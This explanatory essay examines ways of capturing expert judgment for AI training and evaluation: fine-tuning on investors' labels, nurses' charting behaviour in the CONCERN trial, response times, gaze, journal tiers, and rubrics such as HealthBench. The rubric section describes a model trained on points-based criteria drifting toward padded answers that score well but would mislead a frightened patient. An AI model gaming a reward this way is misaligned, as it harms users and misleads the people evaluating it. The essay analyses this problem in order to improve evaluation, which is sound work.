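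| Model | Plain prompt | Expert-written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Automatic methods for improving the prompts didn't raise accuracy further. The investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work, so the researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled examples. According to the version of the study on Bridgewater's own website, the trained model reached 84.7% accuracy on examples not used in training. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best of the other models, at less than a tenth of the cost per task.

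The labels alone weren't enough. A standard training method fell short of 80%, so the researchers had to change how they trained the model. For example, training on the six tasks in rotation worked much better than mixing them in each batch.

Su and colleagues argue that a prompt can only convey what an expert can put into words, while training lets a model develop its own judgment. Their results partly support this, but written instructions accounted for most of the improvement, raising GPT-5.5 from 48.5% to 78.2%. The trained model was another 6.5 points better, though some of that gain may reflect the firm's conventions about where boilerplate begins rather than investing taste. The investors could apparently explain quite a lot once they had specific tasks to write instructions for.

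Accuracy in this study means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so it doesn't show whether the articles they consider relevant lead to better investments. The study also doesn't report how often two investors agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how much the 84.7% could improve. Both organisations behind the study have a commercial interest in the result, since Bridgewater is promoting its AI research and its partner, Thinking Machines, sells the training tool they used. The models they compared came out between February and May 2026, and later ones may do better without special training.

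### Saving experts for contested cases

Bridgewater's way of using its experts' time may be more widely useful than its accuracy figures. The researchers first trained a model on labels from outside vendors whose workers weren't investment experts. The model did badly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors redo all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers ran the model on its training examples and sent an expert the ones where its answer differed from the label. They reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong.

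Training a model on the workers' labels and sending experts only the articles where its labels differ from theirs should catch careless mistakes, because they don't follow a pattern that the model can easily learn. This method is much worse at catching mistakes that the workers make consistently. If they label every article about a small stock market listing as interesting, the model will learn to do the same. Its labels will then match theirs, and no expert will see those articles.

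Developers can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the labels the model accepts. If an expert checks 200 of them and finds 10 wrong, the error rate among the accepted labels is probably between about 2% and 9%. If most of those 10 errors involve small listings, the developer can check the other labels for small listings.

The same approach can work for comparisons. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that academic conferences have AI compare submissions in pairs, use a Bradley-Terry model to rank them roughly, and give extra human reviews to the papers near the borderline. A developer could leave the obvious pairs of outputs to an AI judge and show the expert the close ones.

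The expert's accuracy and the AI judge's agreement with her will probably both look worse than usual on contested pairs, because these are the hardest. If the software keeps choosing pairs based on earlier results, the reliability figure may also be inflated, as Bramley described. A developer should therefore set aside some randomly chosen pairs to measure how well the expert and the AI judge perform, and use the contested pairs for training.

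## Can records of what experts do stand in for feedback?

Experts have to spend time giving verdicts, even without explanations, but many already leave evidence of their judgment by doing their jobs. A worried nurse checks on her patient more often, and a journal editor accepts one paper and turns down another. Developers can use this evidence without asking the experts questions that might tempt them to invent reasons. But they have to work out what the experts' behaviour means.

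### Nurses' worry in the hospital record

Nurses sometimes sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* cites a review of what makes nurses worry about a patient. One trigger is a nurse's conviction, with no rationale, that something is wrong.

An early warning system called CONCERN infers this worry from how nurses fill in electronic records. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes its inputs. For vital signs such as heart rate, the system uses the number of entries and comments, and whether nurses made them at unusual times, rather than the values. It also counts as-needed medicines that nurses gave and scheduled ones they withheld, and searches nursing notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain or an abnormal mental state.

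Nurses' comments on blood oxygen readings show why records of what experts do can stand in for feedback. A nurse may keep a patient's reading normal by repeatedly turning up the supplemental oxygen. Her repeated comments beside those normal readings are a sign that the patient needs more and more help.

The researchers trained the system to predict whether a patient would deteriorate within 24 hours, so patients' outcomes determined which charting patterns mattered. This is safer than treating every sign of worry as correct. But the outcomes were not fully independent of the nurses, because they included emergency calls and transfers to intensive care as well as deaths, cardiac arrests and sepsis.

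CONCERN's high-risk score was roughly as informative about an event 48 hours away as high scores on two standard vital-sign systems were about an event 6 hours away. Its developers often describe this as predicting deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems, but it doesn't mean the typical patient gets an alarm 42 hours sooner.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year at each of two US health systems (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a 2024 preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025). They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use it and 37 to continue as usual. Nurses and doctors in the first group saw a green, yellow or red icon for each patient, which the software updated every hour.

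| | Units with the score | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch estimates this as one death avoided for every 250 patients. Stays were about 8.6% shorter. The preprint's summary gives 11.2%, but that doesn't match its own averages.

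This is a large effect for a coloured icon, and it may be somewhat overstated, for two reasons. First, the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. This leaves out people who died after an emergency transfer to intensive care, and the score led to more of those transfers. It can't explain the whole difference, though. At the usual-care rates, the units with the score would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers, so deaths would still have been lower even if every extra transfer had ended in death. Second, the researchers excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated. If the warnings prompted doctors to discuss resuscitation earlier with dying patients, some of those patients would have dropped out of the count.

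The trial also didn't compare the score with asking nurses how worried they were. Scales for this exist, although they add to the paperwork. In many cases the nurse already knew that the patient was at risk, and CONCERN gave the doctors a way to see it.

### How long a choice takes and where the eyes go

Software that collects experts' choices can also record how long each choice took. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a marker starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap between the two options' scores, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the marker reaches +½ or −½.

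With these boundaries, the chance of each choice is exactly the one in the Bradley-Terry model, but the decision time adds information:

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time (in the model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |

A developer would need hundreds of choices to tell a gap of 4 from a gap of 6 by the choices alone, but the decisions take about 31% less time at the larger gap. The gap can be worked out from both together:

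score gap = average finishing point (+½ or −½) ÷ average decision time

For a gap of 4, the average finishing point is 0.98 × ½ − 0.02 × ½, or about 0.48, and 0.48 ÷ 0.12 gives 4.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this relationship to prove that a model can adapt to a new kind of rater from choices and response times together, but not always from choices alone. In earlier experiments on simpler learning problems, reported in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), including response times substantially reduced the amount of data needed.

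Both the formula and the proof assume that the time an expert takes reflects only the decision. But a doctor comparing two long medical answers spends most of her time reading, and she may also stop to take a phone call. The clearest measurement from real experts is the chess result, where professionals' slower moves were less often the best ones. Time is therefore a useful sign of difficulty, but a developer should compare each expert's times only with that same expert's times on outputs of similar length.

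Eye-tracking can record where an expert looks, which she may not be able to describe. Mehta (2026), in *RadAI*, notes that trainee radiologists often recognise an abnormality once someone points it out but fail to look at it unprompted, and that replaying an expert's gaze helps novices find more. Developers can use gaze to train an AI by having a network predict both the diagnosis and a map of where the radiologist looked. *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2023) describes a project that did this with chest X-rays. Predicting the map pushes the network towards the parts of the image the expert checked and away from accidental cues, such as a hospital's label in the corner.

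*Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking* (2020) reports that gaze data improved a network's performance, but the data came from a single radiologist, and others may look elsewhere. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared five radiologists on the same 41 X-rays and found that their gaze paths had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. That is moderate agreement, and some of it must come from everyone having to check the lungs.

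Gaze records also show what an expert examined but not what she concluded. They would probably miss the skill of the radiologists who sensed cancer from a half-second view but couldn't point to it.

### Training on which journals published which ideas

Institutions also leave records of expert judgment. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained AI models to predict the prestige of the journal that had published a research idea. They and other experts sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers. A language model summarised each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, authors and journal. One pitch was about whether listing video gaming on a résumé affects an applicant's chances.

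For each field, the researchers trained models on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, each labelled only with its tier, and tested them on newer pitches split equally between the tiers. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers.

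| Judge of management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 leading models | 38.8% |
| Model trained to reason in writing | 40.3% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on tiers | 59.2% |

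The majority votes leave out ties, so the experts' results exclude 31 of the 120 pitches. Agreement on the exact tier was close to zero among both the experts (0.047, where 1 is perfect) and the junior researchers (0.032). The experts agreed somewhat more on which ideas ranked higher (0.307). Their confidence, seniority and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. The trained models' confidence was more useful. Across the eight fields, they correctly judged 94.6% of the tenth of pitches they were surest of, although in management that tenth was only 12 pitches.

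The experts had a harder task than these figures suggest. They rated the quality of an idea, but the researchers scored their ratings against where the finished article was published. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because the study was poor, and the experts couldn't see the study. They also had to guess the boundaries between tiers, which the trained models had learned from thousands of examples.

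These boundaries seem to account for much of the gap, at least between AI models. GPT-5.2 placed 31.0% of pitches in the right tier, compared with 55.0% for a trained version of the older GPT-4.1. Gong and colleagues also gave the models, but not the human experts, an easier test: picking which of two pitches came from the higher tier. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, the trained model 84.3%, and the untrained GPT-4.1 76.0%.

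The model that Gong and colleagues rewarded for reasoning in writing to the right tier did much worse than models that learned from the labels directly. They take this as a sign that such judgment is easier to pass on through examples than through stated reasoning, which is relevant to experts who can't explain themselves. That may be right, but they tried only one such method, in one field, and the scoring used in training may partly explain the poor result. The reward was 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for an adjacent one. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.40 points by guessing a middle tier and 0.325 by guessing the top or bottom, but the final test gave no credit for near misses.

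They also found that GPT-5.5 did no better with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%). Both scores are too close to chance to show much about whether reasoning helps, since a model that hasn't learned the tiers can't work them out by reasoning.

### A shared standard, or a map of topics?

Gong and colleagues argue that a field holds a standard that none of its members can state, which Collins called collective tacit knowledge. Individual reviewers' judgments are noisy, but thousands of their decisions contain a consistent pattern that a model can learn. However, the model may only have learned which topics, methods and fashions go with which journals.

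The journal lists give some support to this second reading. In psychology, where the models did best, the second tier has only four journals, including one on research methods and one on environmental psychology. A model could put many pitches on those subjects in the right tier without judging the ideas. In management, four of the five bottom-tier journals have "psychology" or "behavior" in their titles, so a pitch about corporate strategy probably didn't come from one of them.

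The pattern of mistakes in economics also fits. The lower two tiers include many specialist journals, on subjects such as health, population and agriculture. When the best model assigned a pitch to one of these tiers, it was right 97% of the time for the third tier and 91% for the fourth. The top two tiers overlap more in subject, and the model did much worse on them. It identified only 46% of pitches from the five most prestigious journals, and fewer than half of the pitches it put in the second tier belonged there.

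The pitches also contain some details of the methods, not just the ideas. Gong and colleagues write that they removed the methods, but their two sample pitches mention an experimental design and a three-wave survey of couples. Prestigious journals may simply favour certain kinds of study.

Fashion probably matters too. A management model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 rated 46.7% of the new pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, though the older model also had fewer examples. Gong and colleagues think standards had risen, since the older model rated too many pitches as exceptional. Most of what it had learned was still useful five years later, so it can't all have been passing fashion.

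Their main argument against the topic explanation is that untrained models did little better than chance, although their pretraining data probably included a lot about journal rankings. But the researchers had asked those models to judge quality, not to guess the journal, which weakens the argument. When a different prompt named the journals, the models often matched pitches to them by topic and style. They still did worse than the trained models, which suggests that crude matching isn't enough, but training on thousands of examples could teach much finer matching.

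If every researcher had a faint sense of a shared standard, combining many opinions should also reveal it. About 21 junior researchers rated each pitch, but their majority vote was right only 40.8% of the time. They may all have been too generous or too harsh in the same way, or which journal publishes an article may depend a lot on things other than the idea.

Topic and method therefore probably explain a good part of the result, but we don't know how much because Gong and colleagues didn't train a model on topic alone. A better test would use pairs of pitches with the same topic and kind of study, from journals in different tiers. If the model still picked the right one most of the time, the case for a shared standard would be much stronger.

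Prestige is harder to separate out because the tiers measure it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal rankings are a proxy for quality and that a model trained on them may inherit a bias against novel work. An AI research assistant that used such a model to choose projects could become very good at proposing the kinds of work that journals already favor.

### What the record leaves out

A record of behaviour covers only the cases that experts encountered. The journal records leave out ideas that every journal rejected, and they don't show where else an author might have sent a paper. An article's tier therefore reflects the author's ambition as well as the editors' judgment. Hospital records similarly show how doctors treated patients, but not what those doctors would have thought of a chatbot's advice, especially if the chatbot suggested something no doctor had tried.

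The same behaviour can also have different causes. Rossetti and colleagues point out that hospital policies affect charting, and that software can't always tell an expert's actions from a beginner's. A nurse on a busy night may enter six hours of measurements at once, so her record will show the least activity when she is busiest. A doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply without changing a word may have thought the draft excellent, or she may have had forty more to get through.

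People can also change their behaviour once they know how others are using it. CONCERN learned from records that nurses made before it existed. A nurse who knows that extra measurements can turn the icon yellow might take a few more to get a doctor's attention. That might be good for her patient, but frequent measurements would no longer mean what they meant in the old records. A yellow icon could also lead nurses to measure more often, and the extra measurements could then keep it yellow. Researchers could check for this by comparing how nurses in the trial charted similar patients in units with and without the icon. Raters could similarly distort response times if they learn that a quick choice counts as a strong preference.

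Records of behaviour are most useful when an independent outcome shows which patterns matter, as it did for CONCERN. Without such an outcome, a developer can ask the experts to carefully review a random sample of the recorded cases and say whether they approve of what was done. If the doctor looks again at 200 replies she sent unchanged and objects to 40 of them, the developer knows not to count an unchanged reply as approval.

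## Can experts write their standard down as a rubric?

When a doctor reviews 200 old replies, a developer learns which of them were good, but not how to judge the next one. A rubric is meant to solve this. The doctor writes her standard down once, as a list of weighted criteria, and other people or AI models apply it to replies she never sees. Writing a rubric is hard for someone who can't fully explain her judgments, because she has to give reasons for verdicts on replies that don't exist yet.

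### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. A grading model reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets, and software calculates the score:

score = total points for the criteria the answer meets ÷ highest total possible

To evaluate a model, developers average its scores over many questions. To train one, they use the score as the reward, in place of a reward model's prediction.

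Suppose a man of 58 writes that his chest has felt tight since he dug the garden an hour ago, and asks if he has pulled a muscle. A doctor writes five criteria, and a model produces two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions other warning signs, such as breathlessness | +4 | 4 | 0 |
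| Tells him not to drive himself | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tells him to wait and see | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22 ÷ 22 = 1.00 | 18 ÷ 22 = 0.82 |

Answer B is three sentences long and starts with the ambulance. Answer A starts with four paragraphs on how often digging strains the chest muscles, suggests some stretches, and mentions the heart attack and the ambulance at the end. Answer A has a perfect score, but an experienced doctor would probably reject it, because a man hoping for a pulled muscle may stop reading once he thinks he has one. Training on this rubric would push the model towards Answer A.

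The doctor could add a criterion for putting the emergency advice first. The next answer might then begin by saying to call an ambulance, but spend four paragraphs making that sound unnecessary. She would recognise either fault at once, but she might not think of it until she saw it in an answer.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question for the model being tested. Doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

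OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by having doctors judge whether answers met some of the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the doctors, on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, even though "met" is much more common. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases.

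By a simpler count, the doctors all agreed in 77.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer, usually by two doctors. But they chose "met" 77% of the time, and two people choosing it at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases. So although the grader may be as good as another doctor, that isn't a high standard here. The comparison also covered only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations, so it provides little direct evidence about the thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for just one conversation each.

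Clearer criteria would probably help only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length features the study tested explained only about 1% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case.

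Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5-thinking, according to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that by April 2025 the best models were outscoring answers written by doctors. The models' advice wasn't necessarily better, because a doctor who writes three good sentences misses points that a long answer picks up, as Answer B did.

A follow-up, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts the score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these results:

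| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself. In November, *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, left out the original HealthBench because it barely separated strong models from weak ones. The standard deviation of eight models' scores was no more than 4 points. *InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional, where the ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 on communicating with patients but only 55.5 on clinical decisions.

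### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Universities started to replace overall grades with rubrics in the 1990s, and teachers ran into similar problems. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that overall grading and rubrics would give many pieces of work different grades even if nobody made a mistake. Teachers told him about essays that were brilliant overall but not outstanding on every criterion, and about mediocre essays that did well on all of them. Many dealt with this by adjusting individual scores until the total matched the grade they thought was right. A completed rubric can therefore list reasons that the grader worked out after deciding on the grade.

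Sadler thinks the problem is built into the method, for several reasons. A rubric for essays usually has 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected over 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Some works will have important qualities that aren't on the rubric, and graders may not think of a quality until they see it in an essay. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words.

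The criteria that experts do list tend to overlap. A teacher who has scored an essay for "coherence" may find little left to score under "structure". If both scores go into the total, the same strength counts twice.

Adding up points is a further problem because a strength in one area can make up for any weakness in another. An essay that barely addresses the question still earns points for presentation. Fixed weights also prevent a grader from giving an exceptional quality more weight than usual in a particular essay. And a sum ignores how criteria affect each other. Six criteria form 15 pairs, any of which might matter. In the chest pain example, reassurance and emergency advice are each reasonable in a medical answer, but here the reassurance undermines the emergency advice.

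Sadler's account of how a rubric can go wrong is convincing, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because he relied on conversations with colleagues and didn't count cases. When a rubric and an expert disagree, the expert may be the one who is wrong. Sadler acknowledges that overall grades drift over a long session and that a run of excellent essays makes the next one look worse. Formulas have also outperformed experts' overall ratings, as in the Hodgkin's disease study.

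Sadler replies that research on such formulas doesn't carry over to grading, because researchers can check a medical formula against what happened to the patients and nobody can check an essay grade that way. He is right about the difference, but it also weakens his own case, because without an independent outcome he can't show that the overall grade is closer to the truth.

HealthBench avoids part of the problem by giving each conversation its own criteria and weights. Doctors can therefore assign 10 points for recommending an ambulance when the user has chest pain, and leave that criterion out when the user has a sore elbow. But the criteria for each conversation stay the same whatever the model writes, and software still adds up the points.

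### Criteria that change during grading

Experts could try to write better criteria by looking at some outputs first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, using a tool they built called EvalGen. An AI model suggests criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

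Nine people who worked with language models professionally tried to write down criteria for a simple task, checking the names that a model had extracted from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Another participant was unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

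Participants also had criteria they never put into words, which was one reason the automatic checks failed to match their marks. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the match anywhere from 1 to 6. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

This was a small study of software practitioners in a single session, so it doesn't show whether an experienced doctor's criteria would drift as much. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the changes depended on the model's outputs.

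Changing a criterion isn't always an improvement. Two participants at first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model included one, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. They may have realised their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to poor work. A developer can look into this by asking the expert whether she would accept the same fault from a junior colleague.

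A later ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), reports something similar with specialists. A team showed experts a chatbot's replies next to an AI judge's ratings. The experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and they disagreed with some of the judge's rankings.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that to produce a score, the user has to find criteria in the outputs and also compare the outputs, to see what those with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. The resulting rules have to cover every case, including those where two criteria conflict. This is harder than noticing faults, and an expert who judges by recognition may never have done it consciously.

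### When the wording gives away the grade

Even a well-chosen criterion is useless if the grading model doesn't check it against the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge answers to HealthBench questions. They then trained a classifier to test whether the model's verdicts could be predicted from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer.

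The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing would give 50%. Criteria the judge marked as not met tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

An innocent explanation for much of this is that some criteria are hard to meet, and a weak model will miss them whatever it writes. A classifier could learn that criteria about drug interactions usually go unmet even if the judge reads every answer carefully.

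Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with more worrying results. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. It got both wrong in 17.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

They also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the answers the same. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for another. This result is harder to interpret, because a vague answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics would fail both a criterion that it recommends them and a criterion that it advises against them.

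Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than the models that grade HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, so these failure rates probably don't apply to them. But developers can easily run the same tests on their own grader by giving it a criterion with an irrelevant answer, or with two answers that differ only on the point the criterion covers. If the verdict doesn't change, the score isn't measuring what the expert wrote.

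### What rubrics do well

Rubrics let developers apply an expert's standard to far more answers than an expert could grade. For HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* graded 22 models on 525 cases, with eight answers per case from each model, for a total of 92,400 answers. At three minutes per answer, a doctor would need 4,620 hours to grade them. Doctors wrote the criteria once, and developers can reuse them for every new model.

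A rubric also shows developers where an answer lost points, so they can work on those weaknesses. For example, seven of the ten leading models in *InclusionMed* did worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification.

Other people can also challenge a written criterion. Suppose the doctor who passes answers with an outdated dose writes a rubric that awards 5 points for recommending it. A younger colleague can spot the line, show her the research and correct it for every answer at once. Sadler accepts that fairness and openness are good reasons to want explicit criteria, and doubts only that grading this way achieves them.

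Rubrics probably work best for requirements that experts can state and graders can check, such as a correct dose or a necessary warning. They are less suited to telling very good work from the best. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research which found that criteria used as training rewards need to make that distinction. Experts are also likely to find it the hardest one to explain.

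### Testing a rubric against the expert

Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a set of criteria is good enough. Nobody should be able to find outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. No rubric for essays is likely to pass, but a developer can still look for these two kinds of counterexample.

The expert should give overall verdicts on a varied set of answers before she writes her criteria. The developer can then look for answers that she rejected but that score high on the rubric, or that she liked but that score low. Answer A would be among them. In some of these cases the expert will think of a missing criterion, and in others she may decide that the rubric is right and she overlooked something.

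Sometimes the criteria are fine, but adding up the points gives the wrong score. The developer can then make one criterion mandatory, so that an answer that doesn't tell the man to call an ambulance scores zero regardless of its other points. This wouldn't catch Answer A, which does mention the ambulance. To catch it, the rubric would have to require an answer that would get a frightened reader to call one, and someone would have to judge whether it would.

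Each revision needs checking. In *RubricArmor* (2026), which covers AI-written criteria, a reviewing model approves a change only if the new criteria catch the confirmed fault without excluding valid answers. The same rule makes sense for criteria written by people. The developer should also regrade earlier answers after every change, or the scores will mix two standards.

Finally, the expert should judge new answers that weren't used to revise the rubric. If she rejects 5 out of 50 that scored highly on the rubric, the true rejection rate for such answers is probably between about 3% and 22%. A developer might accept that for comparing models, but not for approving medical advice without a doctor's overall verdict.

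## Can a machine state the rule the expert cannot?

An expert who can't write a good rubric can still give verdicts, and a language model can study them and try to write the rubric. Similarly, in chick sexing, outsiders described in words what the expert Heimer Carlson had pointed to.

In most attempts, researchers collect an expert's choices or samples of her work and ask a model to propose rules that would explain them. They then test the rules on cases the model hasn't seen, drop or revise the ones that predict badly, and sometimes repeat the process.

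### From choices to written rules

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn a set of choices between AI answers into a short list of rules. The name comes from constitutional AI, a training method that starts with written principles and uses them to produce choices. The inverse method works like this:

1. A model looks at one pair of answers at a time, along with the choice someone made, and suggests rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
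2. Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. A model goes through the pairs again and says which answer each rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
4. Software drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong.

For example, in one set of 648 human choices, a rule favouring numbered lists applied to about 79 pairs and was right on 58 and wrong on 21, a net score of 37. A rule favouring overly long answers applied to about 521 pairs and was right on 272 and wrong on 249, a net score of 23, so it would rank lower despite covering far more of the data.

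The method can recover rules that researchers have built into a set of choices. Findeis and colleagues made up choices that always favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the method often produced rules close to these.

Rules are harder to learn from real human choices, partly because it is difficult to tell whether they improve a model's predictions. On ordinary data, models agreed with people about as often with the rules as without them, since developers have already trained these models to make choices people like. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that a model following its training would usually be wrong. With rules drawn from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without the rules. The rules clearly contained information about the labels, but 66% is not far above the 50%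 expected from guessing. Tests of rules drawn from an expert's verdicts should include the same comparison with a model that hasn't seen the rules.

Other researchers look for rules inside a reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature and describes it. The researchers then check whether the feature matches or conflicts with human preferences. One feature that matched them activated on texts about themes such as privacy and respect.

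*SparseRM* (2025) picks out the features in a network that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones. On a truthfulness test, one feature had the label "WRONG, untrue remarks". Labels this short are of little use as rubric criteria. They also describe what the network responds to, which may differ from what guided the people who chose the answers.

### Guidance from 320 tutoring exchanges

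Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, make the boldest claim for this approach. They used records of online maths lessons in which a primary school pupil had made a mistake. Each record included the novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, a pupil thought that someone who had four cookies and ate three would have ten left. Both replies praised the attempt, but the novice awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

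Wang and colleagues, who collected these records, had also interviewed four expert maths teachers using cognitive task analysis. From the interviews they built a framework with three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with both replies, and asked it to extract the thinking process of the expert teachers. It produced guidance with eight steps:

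1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example that corrects the mistake.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check that the pupil has understood.
8. End with encouragement.

In the first test of this guidance, GPT-4o was given different kinds of guidance and replied to mistakes in 122 new exchanges. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths replied to five mistakes each, and most of these people read guidance first. GPT-4o graded all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring and, in the first test, also for how human they sounded. The table shows average scores relative to those of the expert teachers' own replies.

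| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies | Novices' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with four teachers | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any exchanges | +0.39 | −0.48 |
| Written from 320 exchanges, limited to three steps | +0.58 | −0.46 |
| Written from 320 exchanges, any number of steps | +0.68 | +0.09 |

The eight-step guidance beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when GPT-4o used it and by 0.517 when novices did. The exchanges seem to have helped, since guidance that GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the framework.

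The improvement was mainly in caring, where novices with the eight-step guidance scored 0.82 points higher than novices with the interview framework. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. This is probably because the guidance tells tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview framework, encouraging the pupil is just one option in a long list.

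The teachers could probably have put this knowledge into words. Most teachers would likely mention praising effort if asked for tips on correcting a child. The interview framework reads more like a scheme for classifying replies than advice for a beginner, so its lower score may reflect its format more than any limit on what the teachers could say.

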